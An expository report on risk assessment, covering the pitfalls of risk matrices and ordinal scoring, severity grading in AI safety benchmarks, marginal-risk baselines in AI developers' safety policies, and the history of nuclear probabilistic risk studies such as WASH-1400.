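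Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, a two-by-two matrix in which frequency falls by exactly as much as severity rises. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on each scale is rated "low", and its size (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A risk with 0.6 and 0.15 is rated "medium", but its size is only 0.09. In this case every low risk is larger than every medium one, so the matrix always ranks such pairs wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank them correctly half the time.

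This is an extreme case, but severe harms do tend to be rarer, partly because safety work has concentrated on them. To see how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for twelve infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Range compression was severe, with risks in the "low" category ranging from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. But the matrix correctly ranked both of its medium risks above all the low ones.

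The researchers got a reversal only when they added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated "medium", while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 stayed "low". They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

The test was fairly undemanding, because transfusion services had already reduced the worst risks and no infection reached the high category. It also compared the matrix with partly made-up numbers. The researchers had no measure of severity, so they assigned 100,000 to HIV and 100 to the Epstein-Barr virus. Nobody had established that HIV is a thousand times as bad, and different values might have changed the "true" ranking.

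### Arithmetic on ranks

Many organisations number their likelihood and severity categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplying 3 by 2 looks reasonable even when the numbers are only labels for those words.

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only the order of the categories. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 put five categories in the same order, so they are equally good. If a conclusion changes when one set replaces the other, it came from the choice of labels. For example, risk A might have the lowest likelihood and the highest severity, while risk B is third from the bottom on likelihood and second from the bottom on severity. If each risk is scored by multiplying its two labels, B ranks higher with the first set (6 against 5), but A ranks higher with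 the second (16 against 8).

| Scoring rule | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1 to 5, multiplied | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | B |
| Labels 1 to 5, added | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | A |
| Labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, multiplied | 1 × 16 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | A |
| Labels 5 to 1, where 1 is worst, multiplied | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | A |

The last rule may look perverse, but JPT reports that five of the 30 oil-industry papers numbered their categories that way.

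Adding ranks makes sense if every step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. If each step means ten times as much, two steps mean a hundred times as much, so adding the ranks is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and Krisper describes these scales as logarithmic. But their boundaries are loose. The second exposure category covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the third those that an average driver meets once a month or more often, so engineers can argue about how to rate a situation that occurs six times a year. They have an incentive to choose the lower rating, because a rating one step lower can halve the work of developing the product.

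People can also use a score without noticing that nobody has decided what it measures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for such arguments. In one of its examples, an organisation sets a risk limit of 0.25 for an AI system that analyses processes. The system scores 0.18 based on testing and field data, so the organisation considers it acceptable for deployment.

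It is unclear from the example what 0.18 measures. If it is the probability that the system will kill somebody this year, both the score and the limit are far too high, but if it is the probability of one misfiled document, the limit may be far too strict. The score might also be a product of ranks, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A system with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 4 on five-point scales would then score 4/25, or 0.16, and pass. If the organisation had instead added the ranks and divided by ten, the same system would have scored 0.5 and failed.

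An organisation that used the template could define its score properly, and Lee and colleagues define theirs more clearly in their own case study of an AI system that helps officials evaluate bids for government contracts. The limit in that study is 5 percent inconsistency between reviewers, and a human working with the AI had 2.8 percent across 200 synthetic cases. This measure has a clear meaning, although it captures disagreement rather than harm.

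### Severity scales in AI safety benchmarks

Similar problems affect benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare the safety of AI models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. In 79 percent, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude answer and a recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks graded severity, for example from 1 to 5 or from A to F.

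Only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a policy on how people may use AI. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement, used labels generated by a language model, or gave no reason. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. They also found it was often unclear whether a step from 1 to 2 added as much harm as a step from 4 to 5, so an average severity of 2.5 is hard to interpret.

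One possible remedy is to ask experts how much each level should count. The researchers did this for their own trial benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. It grades severity with the four levels of an existing clinical assessment, numbered 0 to 3. After consulting experts, the researchers replaced those numbers with 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level now counts ten times as much as level 1 instead of three times as much.

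Replacing the original labels with the experts' weights could easily change which model looks safer. Suppose one model fails six times at level 1 and another fails once at level 3. With the original labels, the first model scores 6 and the second 3, so the first looks worse. With the experts' weights, they score 0.6 and 1, so the second looks worse. The weights are still opinions, but other people can see and dispute them.

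### How people read words for probability

When a matrix uses words for its categories, readers also disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the warning at the CIA, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that when a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, he said about a 65% chance of an attack. The official had assumed the chance was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

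Kent wanted analysts to give each phrase a fixed range, so that "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) similarly used seven phrases with defined ranges, such as "very unlikely" for less than 10 percent and "very likely" for more than 90 percent.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understood these phrases as the panel intended. They gave 223 volunteers sentences from the report, according to Dialogue Earth. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that participants in this line of research took "very unlikely" to mean a 41 percent chance on average. The volunteers in the first study, from 2009, were students and others from one university community, but the team found the same pattern in a representative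 sample of Americans in 2012.

In 2014 Budescu, Por and colleagues extended the work to 25 samples of people in 24 countries, who read the sentences in 17 languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* reports that readers again misunderstood the panel's phrases. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham Now, a news site of Budescu's university.

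An average of 41 percent does not show that a typical reader had 41 percent in mind. Some people may have read "very unlikely" correctly while others took the sentence to mean the opposite and answered 90 percent. The participants were members of the public. A regulator who reads risk reports professionally might do better, although Kent's colleagues were professionals and still disagreed.

The 2014 study also tried printing the numerical range next to each phrase. Fordham Now reports that for the most extreme phrases this doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the panel's. Readers therefore need the numbers where the words appear, not only in definitions at the front of a report. Anthropic gave no range when it described severe misalignment as "very unlikely".

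### Evidence, precision and screening

Ratings sometimes require less evidence than numbers, as their supporters often say. If the evidence puts a likelihood between 0.1 and 3 percent, an analyst can assign it to the category "up to 10 percent" without investigating further. But if the evidence only narrows the likelihood to between 2 and 30 percent, the analyst has to pick a category without enough evidence to settle the choice. As Krisper notes, a category cannot record uncertainty that spans several categories. Writing "2 to 30 percent" would record it and require no more evidence.

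Sorting risks into categories also creates false precision at the boundaries. If yellow starts at 10 percent, risks of 9.9 and 10.1 percent get different colors. Ratings do avoid the false precision of reporting a 1.47 percent chance of catastrophe after asking three people to guess, but so does a range such as 0.5 to 5 percent.

A matrix is probably most useful for sorting a long list of risks quickly. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that matrices direct attention to the top priorities and prompt discussion of risks, which can be more useful than the rating itself. When there is no time to model every risk, a matrix that meets Cox's conditions at least ensures that risks rated red are greater than those rated green.

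Talbot also credits matrices with some consistency, but this claim is weaker. According to an international standard on risk assessment quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, matrices are easy and quick to use, but their results vary significantly between raters. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices lead to better decisions.

When a matrix is used for screening, rating a large risk too low is also a worse mistake than rating a small one too high. Someone will look more closely at the overrated risk and find the error, but the underrated risk drops off the list, as the 9 percent chance of losing $90 million would have done. Teams can reduce this danger by making a rough numerical estimate for any risk that is near both cut-offs or high on either scale.

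Gasiola and colleagues describe another way to screen risks, which they think the EU AI Act follows implicitly. A regulator judges severity first and estimates probability only where the harm would be serious enough. This suits AI because describing a harm is often easier than estimating its likelihood. It also avoids combining two ranks into one, but the result still depends heavily on where the regulator sets the severity threshold.

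### Numerical boundaries

Numerical boundaries solve the problem of vague words, but they do not prevent reversals. The company's matrix had exact cut-offs and still ranked its two risks in the wrong order. The choice of boundaries can even create reversals. JPT reports that when Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel varied the width of the categories in a matrix, small changes could produce large changes in the ranking.

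Better-chosen boundaries limit ranking errors. Suppose each category on both scales covers a factor of ten, such as 1 to 10 percent or $10 million to $100 million, and the score is the sum of the two ranks. Each cell then covers a factor of 100 in expected loss. A risk can still rank above another with nearly ten times the expected loss, but the ranking is always right when the scores differ by at least two. This no longer holds if the top category has no upper limit.

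With these categories, the 9 percent chance of losing $90 million is one step higher on likelihood than the 0.1 percent chance of losing $110 million and one step lower on severity, so the two risks get the same score. This is better than ranking them in the wrong order, but it still hides a 74-fold difference in expected loss that the company could have calculated. If the company has estimates as good as "9 percent" and "$90 million", it should multiply them and use the categories only to present the results.

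### Harms without a common unit

The case for ordered categories is much stronger when severity has no natural unit. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act stated that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes assign these effects a monetary value. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But one person's compensation would be a poor basis for valuing damage to free speech or democracy.

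Ranking avoids the need to set a price. Courts already decide which of two rights matters more in a given case, and Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a series of such decisions could reveal how much weight courts give each right. Other scholars have proposed grading violations by factors such as gravity and duration.

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to look for fraud. The system might wrongly stop a family's income or wrongly send a letter asking for more documents. Nearly everyone would agree that losing the income is worse. If wrongly stopping the income is also at least as likely, it is the greater risk. The agency needs only this ranking, which holds whatever numbers anyone assigns to the two harms.

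But suppose 0.5 percent of families wrongly lose their income and 5 percent wrongly get a letter. Which is worse overall then depends on whether losing the income is more than ten times as bad as getting a letter, and a ranking can't settle that. A matrix would give an answer anyway, because its designers made that judgement when they coloured the cells. The agency would do better to report that, of every 100,000 families, 500 wrongly lose their income and 5,000 wrongly get a letter, and let the people responsible for the policy decide openly how to weigh the two harms.

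## What does a comparison with a baseline show, and what does it hide?

A developer can estimate how much more likely a harm becomes if it releases a particular model, without estimating how dangerous AI is overall. This increase is the marginal risk of the release. It is the part of the risk that the developer controls, since the developer can't remove textbooks from libraries or withdraw other companies' models. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context to give good absolute figures, while a comparison can be informative even when both of the risks being compared are uncertain.

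### The debate on open-weight models

Marginal risk became a common term in AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't monitor how people use it or take it back, and users can train its safeguards away. Critics warned that open models gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that the same information was already on the internet. They wanted to know the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much risk they added beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search.

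"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing whether open models increase the risk of misuse. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Of seven earlier misuse studies checked against these steps, six were incomplete. Their findings may still be correct, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk.

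The researchers also tried the method on two threats and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had long used automated tools to do this, defenders could use the same tools, and the team knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model for it. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Such images also had a long history, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, run them on a phone and get round any safeguards, and there were already victims.

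The first result applied to models from early 2024, which were far weaker at hacking than OpenAI's Astra, so anyone who wants to reuse that result should check it again first.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases a rule for releases on this kind of comparison. An open model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. A weakness of this rule is that filters may prevent an attacker from using the best closed model. The relevant baseline for that attacker is what the closed model will do with its filters on, and a weaker open model without filters could still add a lot to what the attacker can do.

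### Uplift trials

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research relies too much on fixed tests of models and should measure uplift, or how much the models improve their users' performance. The most direct way to do this is a randomised trial, as in medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to a group with an AI system or a comparison group with only the internet, and set both the same task. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in success is probably due to the AI.

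Two early trials, both from 2024, found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues cited them but added that information might not be the main obstacle for an attacker.

A later trial, reported by Hong and colleagues in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models, and the comparison group had only the internet.

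The main measure was whether participants completed the whole workflow. In the AI group 5.2 percent did (about four people), compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group (about five). Chance could easily explain this difference (P = 0.76). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.2 to 2.8.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (P = 0.06). When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a small hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling. "No significant uplift" is a fair description of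 the main result, but the result does not show that there was no uplift, and it can't be assumed to hold for models released a year later.

### From uplift to a probability of harm

An analyst cannot tell how likely an attack is from a factor of 1.4 alone. As in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, the analyst would also need the number of attempts, their chance of success without AI, and the damage from a successful attack. The analyst would then have to work out which steps AI helps with, including those too dangerous to test in a trial, and account for the released model's safeguards and the chance that the police stop the attack.

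Suppose 100 groups try each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through five steps without AI. The chance of at least one success is then about 1 percent a year. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at only one step, the risk rises to about 1.4 percent. If it does so at all five steps, each group's overall chance is multiplied by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, and the risk rises to more than 5 percent. If only one group tries, each of these risks is about 100 times smaller. The trial result is the same in all these cases. Full risk models, which a later section describes, combine uplift with estimates of the other quantities.

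### The choice of baseline

The trial compared AI with the internet, but developers can choose other baselines. Suppose 27 percent of novices complete a dangerous task with a new model. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 percent | 2.7 times |
| The AI tools of 2023 | 12 percent | 2.25 times |
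| The best model now on the market, with its safeguards on | 24 percent | 1.13 times |
| A competitor's poorly protected model | 30 percent | 0.9 times |

The developer could truthfully write that its model nearly triples a novice's chance of success, or that it is less helpful to a novice than a product anyone can already use. A rule that allowed an increase of up to 10 percent would block the model under the first three baselines and permit it under the fourth.

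Comparing today's risk with that of a world without AI measures everything AI has contributed so far, including through earlier models. Comparing it with the risk from the tools of a fixed year measures nearly the same thing, and that baseline is easier to define. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons. A comparison with what is already on the market isolates what one more release would change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk against appropriate base cases, but in this table the same model's increase could be either, depending on the baseline.

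Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum says they provide consistency and clear benchmarks, but warns that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Fixed baselines also become harder to reproduce over time. Researchers running a trial in 2026 with a 2023 baseline have to keep the comparison group from using newer AI, which is now built into search engines and office software.

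*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they meant. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen worry most about a shift to post-AI baselines, because each model could then look safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

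### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to 10 percent to the risk already present, and the risk of some catastrophe starts at 1 percent a year. The first release may raise it to 1.1 percent. That becomes the new baseline, so the second may raise it to 1.21 percent. After n releases that use the full allowance, the risk is

1 percent × 1.1ⁿ.

After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 percent and after twenty about 6.7 percent, although every release has passed. If the regulator had instead allowed a total increase of 50 percent over the original level, the fifth release would have failed, because five increases of 10 percent compound to about 61 percent.

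A developer can also exploit such a rule by taking smaller steps. A model that would raise the risk by 60 percent fails, but the developer can reach the same point through five releases that each pass. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and notes that a limit on the rate of increase would prevent it, though its author had not seen anyone propose one. That limit would have to cover the whole industry. In the post's example, ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, or about 10 percent together. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year.

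Real risk may grow more slowly than this, because a release that only duplicates existing models may add nothing, and better defences can lower the baseline between releases. But individual comparisons with a post-AI baseline would not show whether risk was growing this fast. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation requires somebody to estimate the combined risk.

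A relative rule does not have to let the accepted level of risk rise over time. Williams and colleagues explain that European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because it permits no increase in risk, repeated approvals can't raise the limit. In AI, though, a developer might choose a rival's badly protected model as its "state of the art".

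### The same ratio at different levels

A new model might double the yearly probability of each of two harms that would cost $10 billion, raising the first from one in a million to two in a million and the second from one in ten to two in ten. The ratio is the same, but the expected loss would rise by $10,000 a year for the first harm and by $1 billion a year for the second. A safeguard that prevented the increase for $10 million a year would therefore be worth buying only for the second harm.

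A developer can avoid this problem by reporting the difference in probability instead of the ratio, but the difference doesn't show how large the risk already was. If a model adds one percentage point to a risk, the extra expected loss is the same whether the risk started at 0.1 percent or 30 percent. In the second case, the existing 30 percent is the more urgent problem, and a report that gives only the extra point omits it.

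### Competitors' models in company policies

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their own risk with that of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The clauses vary a good deal:

- OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.
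- Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta's critical threshold applies only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".
- Microsoft considers uplift over available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares with publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

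Under Meta's wording, if two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack would occur even if one of them were unavailable. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the other developer may require very little. If the other developer's filters stop half of all dangerous requests, filters that stop 51 percent would satisfy that condition, although OpenAI would still have to show that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

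It is difficult for a company to show that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk because a rival's model is already riskier. The company has to establish what the rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and what would happen if it relaxed its own. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to assess even their own models and don't publish everything about their safeguards. For misuse, the argument also depends on attackers knowing about the riskier model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The argument is weaker still for accidents such as bad medical advice, because harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

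Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. From October 2024 it also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

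The new policy puts conditions on this reasoning. Anthropic must say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from everyone's models combined. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses a marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow, but feared other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

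### When every developer reasons the same way

These clauses are based on the view that a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds. That is reasonable when the developer can't change the outcome. For example, if attackers already have an equally useful model with no safeguards and know how to use it, one more company's filters may protect nobody.

Suppose ten developers all have strong filters, and the chance of a serious attack is 1 percent a year. If any one of them removes its filters, attackers switch to that model and the chance rises to 5 percent. The first developer to do so adds four percentage points. The other nine can then remove theirs and correctly say that they have added nothing. Once all ten have removed their filters, none of them can lower the risk by restoring its own alone, although together they could bring it back to 1 percent. If each developer is judged by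 how much risk it added when it acted, only the first is responsible for the increase.

The result is different when the models' risks are independent. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, and a second such model could double the probability. If ten developers each released such a model, the chance of at least one loss of control would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. No developer would add more than one percentage point, so a limit of one point per developer would allow all ten models. *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk is only three to ten times smaller than the total, so if the total is unacceptable, the share is unlikely to be negligible.

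These calculations also treat other developers' behaviour as fixed. Under clauses like OpenAI's, one company's weaker safeguards can give another a reason to relax its own. If that happens, the first company has added more risk than its own model creates, so an honest estimate of its marginal risk would include the reactions it expects. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer could end up setting the standard for everyone, either through a sudden race to the bottom or through small steps that nobody notices. They don't propose a replacement rule, but they ask that nobody accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

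Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Even if an AI developer could show that its model made no difference, a court might not accept that as a defence.

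Anthropic concludes that the best solution is for outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. In the example with ten developers, such a body could require all of them to restore their filters at once. To know whether this was worth doing, it would need an estimate of the total risk with and without the filters, which none of the ten marginal estimates provides.

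## What happened when other industries put absolute numbers on risk?

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators wanted an estimate of the total risk from reactors. No reactor of the type they licensed had ever melted its fuel, so they had to calculate the risk instead of observing it. Reactors have since run long enough, and had enough accidents, to check the estimate. Spaceflight and aviation provide two more tests of such estimates.

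### Why nuclear regulators turned to probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, at first assessed reactor safety without probabilities. Engineers listed "credible" accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and designed each plant to survive them. If everything else failed, a containment building was supposed to hold the radioactivity in.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident in which the containment also failed would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give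 a number because they thought it would lend credence to the idea that anyone could have one.

Attempts in the 1960s to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. One contractor, with very little operating data, estimated that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. General Electric estimated the probability of a reactor's emergency shutdown failing when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries estimated it at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

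In 1966 experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could breach the containment building. Until then the AEC could argue that the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, and it might have given up on probabilities if that argument had held. Now it had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, and senators and courts were pressing it to justify that claim. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study, though Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

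### Fault trees and event trees

Rasmussen's team broke the accident down into smaller failures, many of which had happened often enough to leave records. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows it forward, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backward to its possible causes. The causes combine at "and" gates, where all of them must occur, or "or" gates, where one is enough.

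Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then needs at least one of two pumps, and both pumps run on the same power supply. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the power supply 1 time in 1,000. (All these figures are invented.) The fault tree gives

chance that emergency cooling fails ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011.

The analyst multiplies the probabilities at the "and" gate, because both pumps have to fail, and adds them at the "or" gate, where adding is a good approximation if the probabilities are small. The event tree then gives a core melt frequency of 0.001 × 0.0011 per year, or about once in 900,000 years. If the containment fails in one core melt out of ten, a large release of radioactivity happens about once in nine million years.

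The power supply accounts for about 90 percent of the cooling failures, so a third pump would hardly help and a backup power supply would help a lot. That conclusion doesn't depend on how often pipes break. If they break ten times as often as the analyst thinks, the core-melt estimate is ten times too low, but fixing the power supply would still help most.

The weak point is the multiplication 0.01 × 0.01, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. If the same maintenance mistake disables both pumps 1 time in 200, the chance that cooling fails rises from 0.0011 to about 0.006. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to leave out because it appears in neither pump's record.

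### The main figures

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in January 1975, published it that October. The study gave these estimates.

| Accident | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
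| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |

With 100 reactors, this meant one core melt every 200 years. The most likely core melt would kill nobody. According to the executive summary, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was as likely as a meteor strike that killed 1,000. These death counts include only early deaths. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance would also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The NRC estimated that the probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

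The study's sponsors had expected it to confirm the old core-melt estimate of one in a million, but the 1974 draft put the figure at 1 in 17,000. The causes were also unexpected. Wellock recounts that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, not from the enormous pipe break that regulators had designed plants around.

### The Lewis committee and the regulator's retreat

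After complaints in Congress that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including critics and defenders of the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chair. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range was too narrow.

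The reviewers found that Rasmussen's team had not counted operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which pushed the estimate up, and had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which pushed it down. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The reviewers found the calculations so hard to follow that nobody could review them properly.

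A presenter on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were, and he agreed. Analysts on the industry's side were more confident. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, they argued that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But they agreed with Lewis that the error range was too small, by a factor of 13 in their view.

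Lewis and colleagues still called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They trusted it to identify which accidents mattered most but advised against using it to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence in a probability far below the limit set by experience. By 1978, the largest plants had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which showed with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study relied entirely on its model for an estimate 200 times lower than that.

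In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the absolute estimate of overall risk as reliable, but its staff could still use the study's relative estimates, with care, to compare designs and rank accident sequences.

### Three Mile Island and the second study

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal cooling. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped for hours. Misled by their instruments, the operators shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The containment kept nearly all the radioactivity in.

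The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind that Rasmussen's team had ranked near the top. They had also expected the containment to limit the harm, but they had not foreseen the exact sequence. Bartel notes that the team had analysed a plant from a different manufacturer, and that their trees did not include operators turning off the pumps because they misread a meter.

The accident gave much less support to the figure of 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years would be about 2 percent. One accident is not enough to establish a different rate, but it should change the estimate. In May of that year, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) published a way to do this, which treated the study's figure as one expert's opinion and combined it with the operating record, including near misses.

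In a simplified version, suppose an analyst gives the study as much weight as a record of half an accident in 10,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 20,000. Adding one real accident in 400 reactor-years makes 1.5 accidents in 10,400, or about 1 in 6,900. An analyst who trusts the study ten times as much would start with 5 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years and end at about 1 in 16,700. The two analysts still disagree, but another few thousand reactor-years of data would bring their estimates closer together.

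Near misses add information faster than accidents do. For a study published in 1982, NRC analysts reviewed 19,400 reports of events at American plants between 1969 and 1979 and found 52 significant events, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. They used the fault trees to estimate how close each event had come to damaging the core, and concluded that the 1975 figure was too low. An industry institute replied that the analysts' own figure was 30 times too high.

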